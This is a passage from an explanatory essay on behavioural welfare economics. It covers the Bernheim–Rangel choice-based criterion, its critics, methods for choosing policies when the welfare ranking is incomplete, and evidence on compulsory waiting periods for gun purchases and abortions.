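Suppose the rule is replaced with a compulsory one-day wait, during which Omar notices the delivery charge. Dana gets the same lamp a day later. If she would always choose to have it today, the wait makes her unambiguously worse off and the policy fails, however slight the inconvenience. Asymmetric paternalism passes this test only in its pure form, where deliberate choosers lose nothing. Anyone who thinks Omar's $20 justifies Dana's wait has to weigh his gain against her loss, as in the break-even test.

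### Nothing chosen in the domain can be improved upon

Omar gains only if the analyst excludes his order from the welfare-relevant domain. He ordered the lamp at $50 when he could have kept his money. If that order counts, keeping the $50 is not unambiguously better for him, and the new rule helps nobody.

No nudge can pass the test if the domain contains the choice people made before it. By the definition of P*, whatever a person chooses from a menu in the domain can't be unambiguously worse than anything else on that menu, and a nudge changes only the frame, so the old and new choices come from the same menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove a similar result for whole markets. If all choices are welfare-relevant, a competitive market reaches a weak generalised Pareto optimum, however inconsistently consumers choose. Suppose some other allocation were unambiguously better for every consumer. Each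 of them must have been unable to afford her part of it, or she wouldn't have chosen what she did. The alternative would then be worth more at market prices than what firms now produce, so some firm could have made a higher profit, which contradicts the proof's assumption that firms maximise profit.

An intervention can therefore pass the test because it corrects an ordinary market failure, such as pollution, which would justify intervening even if everyone chose perfectly. It can also pass because the analyst has excluded some choices as unreliable. Asymmetric paternalism needs such exclusions, because without them there are no mistaken choosers to help. Bernheim and Rangel think that advocates of libertarian paternalism also exclude choices, often without saying so, and want them to state and defend their reasons.

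Once the analyst has excluded some choices, the remaining ones must favour the new outcome for it to count as an improvement. In Bernheim's example, Norman knows little about finance. Left alone, he saves nothing for retirement. After seeing advertisements that show happy pensioners on cruise ships but give him no information, he saves 10% of his income. He understands his options poorly in both cases, so the analyst sets both choices aside. A neutral adviser then explains what each level of saving would mean for him, Norman shows that he has understood, and he picks 8%. Offered only 0% or 10%, he takes 10%. If advising everyone is too expensive, the advertisements still make Norman better off than leaving him alone, judged by his informed choices.

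The official needs evidence that some people ordered only because they misread the page, and that people who read it correctly lose nothing under the new rule. She doesn't need to know which customers are like Omar. Dana's order can stay in the domain even though it looks the same as Omar's.

### Grounds for excluding a choice

The main reason Bernheim and Rangel accept for disregarding a choice is that the person misunderstood the options, as in Bernheim's definition of a mistake. She may have overlooked some options, forgotten what they lead to, or predicted their consequences wrongly. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who picks x when he hears the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If he received the written part in a dark room, the analyst should go by his choice of x.

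Tests of knowledge can provide this kind of evidence. In an experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, people valued pairs of investments that were identical except in how they were described. For example, $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days comes to about $24, so it should be worth as much as a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. Suppose someone would pay $12 for the first and $18 for the second. The difference alone doesn't show which figure is wrong, but if he also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has reason to drop the $12 and keep the $18, since the plain promise requires no calculation. At a price of $15 he would turn down the first investment and lose $3 by his own valuation. When the experimenters taught people about compound interest, their knowledge improved substantially but their welfare, measured this way, did not, because they had responded to the motivational parts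 of the lesson and raised their valuations indiscriminately.

Regret is weaker evidence. If Norma opens her box of pears and says only that she wishes she had picked the apples, she may have changed her mind.

It can be hard to prove that a choice was a mistake. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till, and treated purchases made without tax on the tag as mistakes. Bernheim objects that shoppers in their survey knew about the tax, so including it on the tag might change how people feel about paying rather than what they know. He would want evidence that shoppers had forgotten about the tax when they chose what to buy.

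Bernheim and Rangel are less strict when evidence is scarce. An analyst may label a situation provisionally suspect, as long as others can check how the conclusions change if they return it to the domain. Bernheim and Rangel also accept that some people, such as small children and those with severe dementia, may make few reliable choices. For these people, the analyst could use the choices of similar people whose judgment is sound.

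Two other grounds for deciding between a person's conflicting choices don't work well. The first is to ask people which choice they want to count, but their answer is another choice in another frame. If Norman decides a week ahead that his advance orders should overrule his last-minute ones, he is favoring advance planning while planning in advance. The second is to follow whatever the person chooses most often, but there's no natural way to count frames, and a rare frame may be the only one in which somebody explains the options properly.

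None of this helps much with impulsive choices, because hungry or impatient people may have all the facts right. Justifying a waiting period to protect them therefore requires another argument, such as the one Bernheim and Rangel make about addiction.

### When the ranking is too coarse

If the analyst excludes little, P* may leave most of the important comparisons open. Present bias is the worst case. Suppose the domain includes all of a present-biased person's decisions, and that she foresees her own future behaviour correctly. With no ordinary discounting, Bernheim and Rangel's result is that plan A is unambiguously better than plan B only if

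u₀(A) + βu₁(A) + β²u₂(A) + … > u₀(B) + β[u₁(B) + u₂(B) + …]

where u₀, u₁ and so on are the enjoyments on successive days, measured so that consuming nothing counts as zero. On the left, β applies again for each further day of waiting. The reason is that the domain includes decisions that unfold in stages, with a new temptation each day, and someone who expects to give in tomorrow has less reason to hold out today. If β is 0.95, a reward in 30 days is unambiguously better than a treat today only if it is about 4.7 times as good. A reward in a year has to be about 135 million times as good. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may help with short delays but not with retirement.

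Bernheim and Rangel suggest a possible way out. The analyst could exclude decisions made in stages and keep those in which the person commits to a whole plan at once, arguing that only the latter reflect a single coherent point of view. The reward then has to be only about 5% better than the treat, whether it comes in a month or a year. This result depends almost entirely on the exclusion, and the justification for the exclusion is weak. They concede that they have no general definition of coherence, and that any choice is coherent when viewed alone.

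Other economists prefer to start with a theory of how people choose. Manzini and Mariotti argue for this approach in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*. Benkert and Netzer (2018) use it in *Informational Requirements of Nudging* to ask when an official could learn enough from people's choices to justify a nudge. They assume that a person has a preference but makes mistakes, and that the official sees what she chooses under different frames. The official can learn enough under some models of behaviour, but under others no number of choices is sufficient. In a press release from the science news service idw, Netzer concludes that nobody can settle whether nudging makes sense until economics, psychology and neuroscience offer a consistent way to assess it.

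So a model can fill gaps in P*, but only for those who accept the model. Bernheim replies that the gaps reflect the limits of what we know, and that an analyst who wants sharper conclusions should look for better evidence about which choices to exclude. The gaps can also matter less than one would expect. When Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov studied default contributions to 401(k) plans, workers behaved as though opting out were extremely costly, and it was unclear whether to count that cost in full or treat most of it as an illusion. Despite the conflicting choices, the welfare estimates fell in a narrow range, because only workers who opt out bear the cost, and they are the ones for whom it is low.

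### Options that people overlook

When people fail to notice an option, P* can rank options wrongly, which is worse than leaving them unranked. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, in *Revealed Attention*, warn that welfare judgments can mislead if the analyst does not specify how people choose. Suppose Priya would prefer a shop's own coffee to a famous brand, but never notices it because the famous brand has a bright display. She buys the famous brand whenever the shop has both, so P* ranks it above the shop's own coffee, contrary to her preference.

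Masatlioglu and his co-authors show how to infer what people notice from what they buy. They assume that removing an item a shopper has overlooked doesn't change which other items she notices. If removing an item she wasn't buying changes what she buys, she must have noticed that item and preferred what she was buying before. Removing the shop's own coffee doesn't change what Priya buys, so this method doesn't show that she prefers the famous brand. Some assumption about attention is unavoidable, since a shopper who notices only one item will buy it whatever her tastes are.

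Bernheim and Rangel can reply that inattention is one of their grounds for excluding a choice. If someone hands Priya both packets and she picks the shop's own, and the analyst discards her earlier purchases, P* ranks the coffees correctly. This is a fair defence, but it requires the analyst to suspect a problem first. Bernheim suggests tracking people's eye movements or testing how well they remember the options. Without such evidence, Priya's purchases look consistent, and the analyst has no reason to doubt them. The same difficulty arises when a customer never sees a cheaper phone plan.

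### Does excluding choices assume an ideal reasoner?

Robert Sugden, an economist who opposes most attempts to correct people's choices, accepts leaving conflicting options unranked but objects to discarding some choices. In his view, most behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, and try to work out what the inner agent wants. No psychologist has found such an agent, and our sense of what matters in life may shift with the situation as much as our choices do. He argues that Bernheim and Rangel avoid this picture when they leave options unranked but return to it when they discard a choice, because they are then reconstructing what the person would have chosen had she reasoned correctly.

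Bernheim answers that he corrects only errors of fact and logic, and leaves people's goals alone. Sugden accepts this for the boxes of fruit, but not for compound interest. To Sugden, a growth rate and a final payment are like two languages for describing the same investment, and neither is more correct. He argues that someone who can't translate between them has not necessarily made a mistake in either, and he considers it elitist to infer everyday errors from a failed mathematics test.

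Sugden is right that a failed test doesn't show what someone was thinking when she named her price. But the two descriptions aren't equally useful to a person who wants to know what she will be able to spend. Defenders of the exclusion can check this by asking what she would pay for the missing information. If she would pay to learn the final sum when told only the growth rate, but would pay nothing to learn the rate when told the sum, then she cares about the sum rather than the rate.

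Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach without assuming that people have an inner rational agent. She suggests that people choosing a snack want it to be cheap, healthy and tasty, but may have no settled view of how to trade these off. If they take whichever snack is at eye level, they needn't be making a mistake, because their desires may not determine a best snack. In that case, P* is right to leave the options unranked. By contrast, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies because he wrongly thinks they contain meat is making a mistake, since his own desires favour the pie.

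Thoma still worries about correcting people's choice of means. Some liberals would let people pursue their own goals even when those goals are bad for them, and it isn't obvious why these liberals should be less willing to let people choose a poor way of reaching their goals. This objection applies to cancelling Omar's order for him, but showing him the full price largely avoids it, because he still decides whether to order the lamp.

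## Choosing a policy when the welfare ranking is incomplete

Ravi wants to take out his savings and buy a boat. He is certain in the showroom but would turn the same boat down at home. An official can let him withdraw the money, make him wait briefly first, or forbid the withdrawal. The table shows how good each policy is for Ravi, depending on whether his impulse is a mistake.

| Policy | Payoff if the impulse is a mistake | Payoff if the impulse is genuine |
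|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −100 | 20 |
| Short delay | −10 | 15 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

A delay gives Ravi time to change his mind if he is making a mistake, and gets him the boat a little late if he isn't. The two columns rank the policies in opposite orders, so P* doesn't rank any policy above another, but the official still has to choose one. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, points out that such gaps in a welfare ranking can make many or even all allocations Pareto optimal.

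Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggest treating the possible views of one person's welfare as economists treat different people. A ban that suits Ravi at home but frustrates him in the showroom is then like a policy that helps one citizen and harms another, and economists have several methods for weighing such gains and losses.

### What the planner has to assume

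Naik and Reck assume that there is a correct ranking of Ravi's options, complete and consistent, which they call his normative preference. They also assume that his choices are consistent within each frame, and that in one frame, called the normative frame, his choices match his normative preference. The planner doesn't know which frame that is. But if Ravi prefers one option to another in every frame, he prefers it in the normative frame too, so the planner can count it as better.

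Bernheim and Rangel avoided assuming that a normative preference exists. Assuming that people choose consistently within a frame also excludes those who overlook some of their options, so the method can't help Priya, who never notices the coffee she would like best.

The planner must be able to rank any two outcomes, must respect any preference that Ravi has in every frame, and must not reverse a clear ranking because of a tiny change. Suppose also that Ravi wants more money in every frame. Naik and Reck show that the planner's ranking can then depend only on how well off Ravi is according to each frame. Otherwise, she could prefer one of two outcomes that are equally good for him in every frame. If the other outcome then gave him an extra penny, he would prefer it in every frame, but a penny would be too little to reverse her ranking, so she would violate the requirement to respect his preference.

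This keeps the planner's own tastes out of the decision, but she still has to decide how to weigh a gain in one frame against a loss in another.

### Averaging over the frames

The simplest method is a weighted average. If u(x, f) is how good outcome x is for Ravi according to frame f, the planner gives each frame a weight ψ(f), with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the policy with the highest

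w(x) = ψ(f₁)u(x, f₁) + ψ(f₂)u(x, f₂) + …

A weight can stand for the probability that a frame is the normative one, or for an ethical judgment about how much that view of Ravi's welfare should count. Let q be the weight on the view that his impulse is a mistake. The weighted averages are 20 − 120q for no intervention, 15 − 25q for the delay and 0 for the ban. The delay is therefore best when q is between about 5% and 60%, so a planner who can't decide between 10% and 50% can still choose it. The lower limit is the break-even share from the cost-benefit test, C/(B + C), with B = 90 and C = 5. The arithmetic is the same even though p in that test was the share of people who are mistaken and q expresses doubt about one man.

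Weights also help with present bias, where P* leaves most comparisons open. With a β of 0.7, someone choosing today between $100 now and $120 next week compares 100 with 84. Naik and Reck suppose that next week she will also care about the past but discount it by the same factor, so she will then compare 70 with 120. If the planner weights the two points of view equally, the totals are 170 and 204, and the planner favours waiting. In general, the person gives extra importance to whichever day she is in. Equal weights cancel out this extra importance, so the planner ranks plans as a patient person would.

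A planner can thus favor patience without calling impatience an error, which answers part of Bernheim's objection. But the result depends on people's preferences about the past, which nobody can observe through their choices. Naik and Reck admit that this is "philosophically confusing". The result also requires present bias to be equally strong throughout life. If people are impatient only when young, the planner must decide how much weight to give their younger selves.

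### Spread and worst cases

Some planners may want to avoid policies that look excellent on one view and terrible on another. They can do so by passing each payoff through a function ω that rises ever more slowly, so that a gain counts for less on a view that already has Ravi doing well. Naik and Reck show that the planner's score for a policy is then approximately

ω(m) + ½ω″(m) × Var

where m is the policy's average payoff across frames and Var is the variance of its payoffs. Because ω flattens out, ω″ is negative and spread lowers the score. With q at 50%, the delay has an average of 2.5 and a variance of about 156. A planner who simply deducted 0.02 for each unit of variance would score it at −0.6 and prefer the ban, which scores zero.

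Both methods require the planner to settle on one set of weights. If she can't, Naik and Reck suggest she list all the weightings she finds plausible, find each policy's lowest average across the list, and choose the policy whose lowest average is highest. They adapt this rule from a model by the decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. The list might include every possible weighting of the frames she takes seriously, or only those close to her best guess.

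Suppose she thinks q is between 20% and 50%. The delay's lowest average is then 2.5, at 50%, which still beats the ban. If she thinks q could be as high as 70%, the delay's lowest average is −2.5 and the ban wins. If she considers every value of q possible, she compares the policies by their lowest payoffs. These are −100, −10 and 0, so the ban wins again. This extreme version resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare.

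Naik and Reck call a policy a *robust optimum* if its lowest average over the plausible weightings is at least as high as any other policy's. A *globally robust optimum* is a policy that is best under every possible weighting. This is much harder to achieve, because no other policy may have a better outcome under any frame. Ravi's case has no globally robust optimum, since the ban is best if he is mistaken and not intervening is best if he isn't.

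### Minimising regret

Planners without firm weights can also use minimax regret. A policy's regret on a given view is how far it falls short of the best policy on that view. The planner chooses the policy whose largest regret across all views is smallest.

| Policy | Regret if the impulse is a mistake | Regret if the impulse is genuine | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100 | 0 | 100 |
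| Short delay | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Ban | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The delay wins. It is never the best policy on either view, but it is never far from the best.

The worst-case rule gives a different answer partly because of how the original table compares the two columns. The table gives the ban a payoff of zero in both, which implies that Ravi without a boat is equally well off whether or not he really wanted one. One could argue instead that a man who longs for a boat and can't have it is worse off than a man who is content on land. If the difference is 20, every number in the "genuine" column falls by 20, to 0, −5 and −20. The worst payoffs are then −100 for no intervention, −10 for the delay and −20 for the ban, so the rule favours the delay. If the difference is 120, the column becomes −100, −105 and −120, and the rule favours no intervention.

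So any of the three policies can rank first under the worst-case rule, even though Ravi would still gain or lose the same amount by moving from one policy to another. The penalty for spread also depends on comparing welfare across columns. Regret doesn't, because it compares policies only within a column, and neither does the weighted average, because lowering a column lowers every policy's average equally.

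Regret and averages still depend on the units in each column. If the planner gives the payoffs in the "genuine" column less than half their current weight, the ban's largest regret drops below 10 and the ban beats the delay.

Naik and Reck suggest finding a situation in which all the views plausibly agree about how well off the person is and how much extra money is worth to him, then measuring every outcome by the amount of money that would make that situation equally good. They don't claim to have solved the problem of comparison, which economists also face when they compare the welfare of different people. Such a situation is easy to find in some models, but it isn't obvious what it would be in Ravi's case.

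Minimax regret is also flawed, because adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the official could also send Ravi to compulsory counselling, worth 30 if his impulse is a mistake and −50 if it is genuine. The best payoff in the first column rises to 30, so the delay's largest regret becomes 40 and the ban's becomes 30. The official won't choose counselling, because its regret could be as high as 70, but adding it changes her choice from the delay to the ban.

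### Defaults

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, apply this sort of reasoning to pension plans. Suppose a worker would gain $60 by changing her contribution rate, but stays at the default because she behaves as though changing it would cost her $100. Goldin and Reck call the $100 an *as-if cost* and write π for the share of it that really makes her worse off. If the paperwork is as bad as she thinks, π is 1. If she never thinks about her pension, π is 0. If she is present-biased with a β of 0.7, $70 worth of paperwork can feel like $100, and π is 0.7. Making her choose a rate gives her the $60 but costs her $100 × π, so it helps her only if π is below 0.6.

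An employer can make everyone choose by having no default, or by setting one so extreme that everyone opts out, such as a very high contribution rate. Goldin and Reck prove that an extreme default is the best possible if π is low enough for all workers, and the worst possible if π is high enough. The official therefore has to take a position on π.

Naik and Reck ask which default is robust. If the employer knows which rate a worker would pick, making it the default is globally robust. She gets the rate she wants and never has to opt out, so it doesn't matter whether opting out is really a burden. Usually the employer doesn't know. In the version of the model that Naik and Reck solve, the choice is then between an extreme default and the average of the rates that workers would pick, which minimizes opting out. The extreme default is robust only if it is best under every plausible value of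 π (ignoring ties).

Opt-out costs can lower welfare but never raise it, so the worst case is always the highest plausible value of π. A cautious planner forces people to choose only if doing so would be right even at that value.

Using data from one American employer, Goldin and Reck estimate an average as-if cost of about $2,000 for an employee on the median salary of $40,000. Forcing a choice is best if less than 8% of that cost, or about $160, is real. If more of it is real, the best policy is a default contribution of 6% of pay, the rate at which the employer's matching contributions reach their maximum. $160 is about a day's pay, and few people spend a whole day choosing a contribution rate. The case for making people choose is therefore fairly strong at this firm if only time counts, but much less clear if worry and mental effort count too.

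These results qualify the finding by Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov that doubts about opt-out costs made little difference to the best default. Goldin and Reck agree when the employer can't make people choose, but when it can, the best policy depends on π.

The calculation also assumes that people who choose for themselves choose well. Goldin and Reck show that if workers save too little even when they choose actively, a default that keeps some of them at a higher rate may be better than making everyone choose, even if π is zero. So making people choose is justified only if they greatly exaggerate the cost of opting out but don't make large mistakes once they opt out.

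### Corrective taxes

When the planner is unsure whether an impulse is a mistake, the weighted average leads to a partial tax. Suppose a shopper values a bag of potato chips at 30 cents more in the shop than she did the day before. If the extra 30 cents is certainly a mistake, the best tax is 30 cents a bag, assuming the government returns the revenue and the shopper perceives the tax correctly. If the chance of a mistake is 50%, the best tax is 15 cents.

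A planner who uses the worst-case rule moves the tax towards the level that is best under whichever view implies the shopper is worse off. Suppose the plausible chance of a mistake runs from 30% to 70%, and that she would be equally well off without chips on both views. Once she has bought some, she is worse off on the view that her craving is a mistake. The planner therefore uses the 70% figure and sets a tax of 21 cents.

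The same caution can also lead to a smaller correction. Suppose a workout seems $6 less worthwhile when it is time to go to the gym than it did the day before. If 50% of that drop is a mistake, the best subsidy is $3 a visit. But someone who goes is worse off if her reluctance is genuine, because she then suffers through the workout. The cautious planner therefore uses the 30% figure and offers only $1.80. Whether caution raises or lowers the correction depends on where the two views agree about her welfare, so the difficulty of comparing welfare levels affects tax rates too.

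### Where the weights come from

Somebody has to choose the weights, and data on choices can't determine them. Economists have tried several ways to deal with this problem. One is to appeal to a principle, such as that people should be consistent over time. Another is to ask people beforehand how much they would pay to receive a nudge. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky used a third approach to study taxes on sugary drinks. They looked at what well-informed people without self-control problems buy, and assumed that similar people would buy the same if they weren't making mistakes.

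Naik and Reck describe how the third method can fail. People who say they have no trouble with self-control may be wrong. People who know a lot about nutrition may have learned it because they care unusually strongly about their health, in which case their shopping is a poor guide to what others want. The pleasure of giving in to a craving might also be a real benefit that well-informed people don't happen to experience. Better data could help with the first two problems, but not the last. Naik and Reck conclude that all such methods need "untestable normative judgments."

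They see their method as a way to find out how much those judgments matter. For example, two officials who put the chance that Ravi is mistaken at 10% and 50% should both choose the delay. But the disagreement does affect the choice when officials' judgments fall on opposite sides of a threshold, as they easily could with the $160 for pension plans. The method also assumes that there is a fact about which frame is right. If Thoma is correct that people sometimes have no settled view of how to trade off their desires, a 50% chance that Ravi is mistaken isn't a probability of anything, and the planner can use the weights only as ethical judgments.

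### Caution and heavy intervention

In Ravi's case, the worst-case rule supported the most restrictive policy available. Manski and Sheshinski (2024), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, show that this can happen quite generally. They consider a planner who can either require everyone to take the treatment that works best on average or let people choose. From a randomised trial, she knows how well the treatment works when everyone gets it, but not how well people would choose. If she cannot rule out that free choice would do worse, the worst-case rule always selects the mandate.

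Their example is the Perry Preschool Project, an American experiment in which 67% of children who attended the preschool later finished high school, compared with 49% of those who didn't. The two figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% of children would finish with or without preschool. If exactly 16% would, then 51% would finish only with preschool and 33% only without it. In that case, the graduation rate would be 100% if parents always chose correctly and 16% if they always chose wrongly.

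The largest regret is therefore 33 percentage points (100 − 67) for requiring preschool and 51 (67 − 16) for free choice. Minimax regret also selects the mandate if the planner thinks that parents might get every decision wrong. Now suppose she knows that parents either choose perfectly or choose in a way unrelated to what would suit their child. The lowest possible graduation rate under free choice is then 49%, so its largest regret falls to 18 points (67 − 49). This is less than the mandate's 33, so minimax regret selects free choice. The worst-case rule still selects the mandate, because 49% is less than 67%.

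The bias is towards policies with known results, which need not be restrictive. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well people do under the current policy and what share of them would prefer a new one, but not how much anyone would gain or lose. The new policy might ruin everyone who opposes it and barely help its supporters, so under the worst-case rule she keeps the current policy even if 99% of people prefer the new one. Under minimax regret, her choice depends on that share. If welfare runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.4 under the current policy, she should switch once more than 40% of people prefer the new one.

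## Compulsory waiting before a decision takes effect

A compulsory wait leaves every option open and gives strong emotions such as excitement or anger time to pass. In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer and his co-authors use a simple model to work out who gains from a wait and who loses. Acting now is worth μ to a person, compared with not acting. Emotion makes it seem worth μ + ε, so he acts if μ + ε is above zero. After a wait he judges correctly, but acting late is worth only μ′, which is less than μ, so he acts only if μ′ is above zero.

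Suppose a man buys a convertible on the first warm Saturday of the year. The sunshine makes the car seem worth $2,000 more to him than it is, and waiting a week would deprive him of $50 worth of driving. The table shows how a one-week wait affects him, depending on the car's true value to him minus its price.

| Real value of the car, less its price (μ) | Without a wait | With a wait | Effect of the wait |
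|---|---|---|---|
| −$2,500 | doesn't buy | doesn't buy | none |
| −$1,500 | buys | doesn't buy | gains $1,500 |
| $30 | buys | doesn't buy | loses $30 |
| $3,000 | buys | buys | loses $50 |

No buyer can gain more than ε from the wait, here $2,000, because a car that was too expensive for him by more than that wouldn't have tempted him even in the sunshine. No buyer loses more than μ − μ′, here $50, as long as he can still buy the car a week later. If the wait leads a man to give up a car worth $30 more to him than its price, he loses only that $30. A man who values the car at $3,000 above its price loses the full $50 and gains nothing, even if the sunshine did excite him, because he was going to make the right choice anyway.

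### When a wait is worthwhile

Write d for the cost of waiting, μ − μ′. Suppose that shoppers' values for the car, less its price, are spread evenly up to a maximum of M, with n shoppers for each dollar, and that a share p of them are excited. Then

gain to people saved from a mistake = ½npε²

loss to people who should have bought at once = n(dM − ½d²)

The number of excited shoppers who would buy by mistake is npε, and their mistakes cost them ½ε on average. There are nM shoppers for whom the car is worth buying. Nearly all of them lose d, and the ½d² allows for the few who give up and lose less. If d is small compared with M, the gain is larger than the loss when, roughly,

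p > 2dM/ε²

With M at $10,000 and the other figures as before, the wait is worthwhile if more than about 25% of shoppers are excited. If the sunshine adds $4,000 to the car's apparent value, about 6% is enough. If it adds only $1,000, the wait barely breaks even when everyone is excited. Doubling the error divides the required share by four, while halving the cost of the wait only halves it. The error has a larger effect because a stronger feeling leads more people to buy by mistake and makes their mistakes worse.

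Compulsory waits are much better suited to strong passions than to mild ones. Unlike a small tax on potato chips, a short wait isn't automatically worthwhile, because the government can refund tax revenue but not the time people spend waiting.

### Does the error fade?

The model assumes that the error is gone by the end of the wait. That is plausible for anger or a craving, but present bias, as economists usually model it, doesn't fade. Someone with a β of 0.7 takes $100 today over $120 next week. If she has to wait a month and is then offered $100 on the spot or $120 a week later, she still takes the $100. She would choose the $120 if she had to commit at the start of the month, when both payments were in the future.

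Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, tested whether waiting before choosing changes how people schedule work. They hired 122 people online, for $20 each, to count the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, at about a minute per table. People could divide the work between two one-hour periods, and postponing it usually meant doing more. On one schedule, for example, they could choose anything from 40 tables, all in the first period, to 60, all in the second. People who chose as soon as they saw the schedules assigned an average of 30 tables to the first period, while those who waited an hour before choosing assigned 35. Those who waited chose to finish everything in the first period 73% of the time, compared with 46% for those who chose immediately.

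A further group chose immediately, but for work that would start an hour later. They put just under 32 tables in the first period, which made them less patient than those who had waited. If present bias explained the results, they should have been at least as patient. Another group waited an hour without seeing the schedules, and then chose much like people who hadn't waited. So waiting helped only those who already knew what they would be choosing between. A shop that made customers wait a day before telling them the price would inconvenience them and lose most of the benefit of the wait.

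The online workers could have used the hour to ask a friend for advice. Imas and his co-authors therefore repeated the comparison in a laboratory, where 72 people had no access to their phones, and found an effect of 14%, against 17% online. Those who had waited did no better on trick questions they hadn't seen before, which suggests that they had been thinking about the work schedules, not becoming more thoughtful in general.

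The same researchers ran a study with 258 customers of a small grocery in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each customer received a coupon for one bag of flour, which gained another bag for every day the customer kept it, up to five. When customers could use the coupon immediately, 25% took the single bag. When the whole schedule was shifted a day later, so that they had to wait until the next day to use the coupon, 9% did. This is weaker evidence, as Imas and colleagues acknowledge. Customers who could use the coupon immediately were already in the shop, whereas the others had to come back whatever they chose. Some may also have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later.

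All three studies involved small stakes and waits of an hour or a day. The researchers leave open whether waiting also improves decisions about saving and borrowing, and whether it still works once people are used to it.

### Buying a gun

Some American states make people wait several days between buying a gun and receiving it. Suicide during a crisis that would have passed is one of the largest mistakes a person can make, and suicide attempts with a gun are so often fatal that even a short delay could save lives.

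Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used county death records from 1959 to 2019 to compare ten states that introduced waiting periods with 13 that never had them. For each county with a waiting period, they predicted what the suicide rate would have been without one, based on its own past and on what happened in counties that had no waiting period at the time. They estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 12%, or 0.92 a year for every 100,000 people. In a separate comparison, gun suicides rose by 4.5% in eight states that repealed their waiting periods, relative to six that kept them. Each extra day of waiting was associated with 0.74% fewer gun suicides, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

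Some of their other results make it doubtful that the wait accounts for the whole 12%. After repeal, suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%, nearly three times as much as gun suicides, although a law about buying guns has no obvious effect on them. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that states often pass several gun laws together, and that states adopting waiting periods may also have been investing in mental health services.

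The estimates for particular groups are even harder to believe. Gun suicides among white people are estimated to have fallen by 14.4 per 100,000. White people made up well over half of the population throughout, so this alone should have lowered the overall rate by more than 7 per 100,000, which is nearly eight times the fall that the researchers found. Each extra day of waiting is estimated to reduce gun suicides among white people by 25.6%, so four extra days would eliminate them. Among people aged 55 and over, the estimated fall is 40%, but chance could easily produce a result that large (p = 0.18), and gun suicides in this group also fell after repeal.

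Earlier estimates are mostly smaller. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared states between 1970 and 2014 and found 7–11% fewer gun suicides where there was a waiting period. That result does not hold when they allow each state its own long-term trend. They also used the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from 1994 to 1998. Those states had not chosen the policy, so local politics is less likely to explain what followed. Gun suicides fell by 6%, although in some versions of the analysis suicides by other methods rose and offset part of the fall.

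Hadah and his co-authors cite three more studies. Griffin Edwards and co-authors (2018) put the reduction at 2–7%. John Donohue and co-authors (2023) found that it was concentrated among younger people, which is hard to reconcile with a 40% fall among those over 55. Grace Arnold and Mitchell Priestley (2025) found that waits do less good in counties close to a state without one, presumably because buyers can drive across the border. This is some of the better evidence that the wait itself matters, since better mental health care would not become less effective near a state line. Together, the studies make a reduction of around 5% easier to defend than one of 12%.

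Even a 5% reduction would be a large benefit, at about 0.4 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people. Hadah and his co-authors use the official American figure of $13.7 million a life, which makes the benefit worth about $55 a year for each resident. If one resident in 20 buys a gun in a given year, the wait would have to cost the average buyer about $1,100 to cancel out the benefit. This calculation counts every death prevented as a gain to the person who would have died, which is easiest to defend when the crisis would have passed within days.

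Hadah and his co-authors describe the burden on lawful buyers as minimal, but they don't measure it. It probably is minimal for a hunter who buys a rifle well before the season opens. It could be much greater for a woman whose former partner has threatened her and who wants a gun that night.

Luca and his co-authors also estimate that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17%. That is a strong argument for waiting periods, but not a paternalistic one, because it is about protecting people other than those who have to wait. A legislator deciding whether to pass the law should count both the homicides and the suicides it would prevent, but only the prevented suicides belong in B when judging whether the law helps the people it restricts.

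### Waiting for an abortion

A wait can be much harder on people who have already decided. Many American states have required women to wait, most often for 24 hours, between counselling and an abortion. Utah's governor defended a longer wait in 2012 as time for a woman "to fully weigh her options". A federal judge who blocked Tennessee's law for several months from October 2020 called the suggestion that women need to cool off "highly insulting and paternalistic".

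Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, looked for evidence to distinguish between these views. Some states let women receive the counselling remotely, so they had to wait but needed only one trip to a clinic. Others required two trips. Myers compared changes across states from 1992 to 2018, before the Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion in 2022. She found that requiring two trips reduced abortions by 8.9%, increased births by 1.5%, and increased the share of abortions that took place in the second trimester by 19.1%. One-trip waits increased second-trimester abortions by 3.2% in their first full year but had no substantial lasting effect on the number of abortions or births.

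Myers argues that the number of trips shouldn't matter so much if women were using the time to reconsider. Two-trip waits also increased births most in counties far from a clinic or with high poverty or unemployment, and more among Black and Hispanic women than white women. She concludes that the journey accounts for most of the effect, rather than the time to think. Surveys are consistent with this. About 90% of women are confident of their decision when they first contact a clinic. Of 500 women who attended compulsory counselling in Utah, fewer than 5% said the visit and the wait had made them less certain.

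This evidence has some gaps. Counselling in person may persuade some women whom a phone call would not, so travel may not explain the whole effect of requiring a second trip. Birth records can't show whether a particular woman changed her mind or couldn't get back to the clinic.

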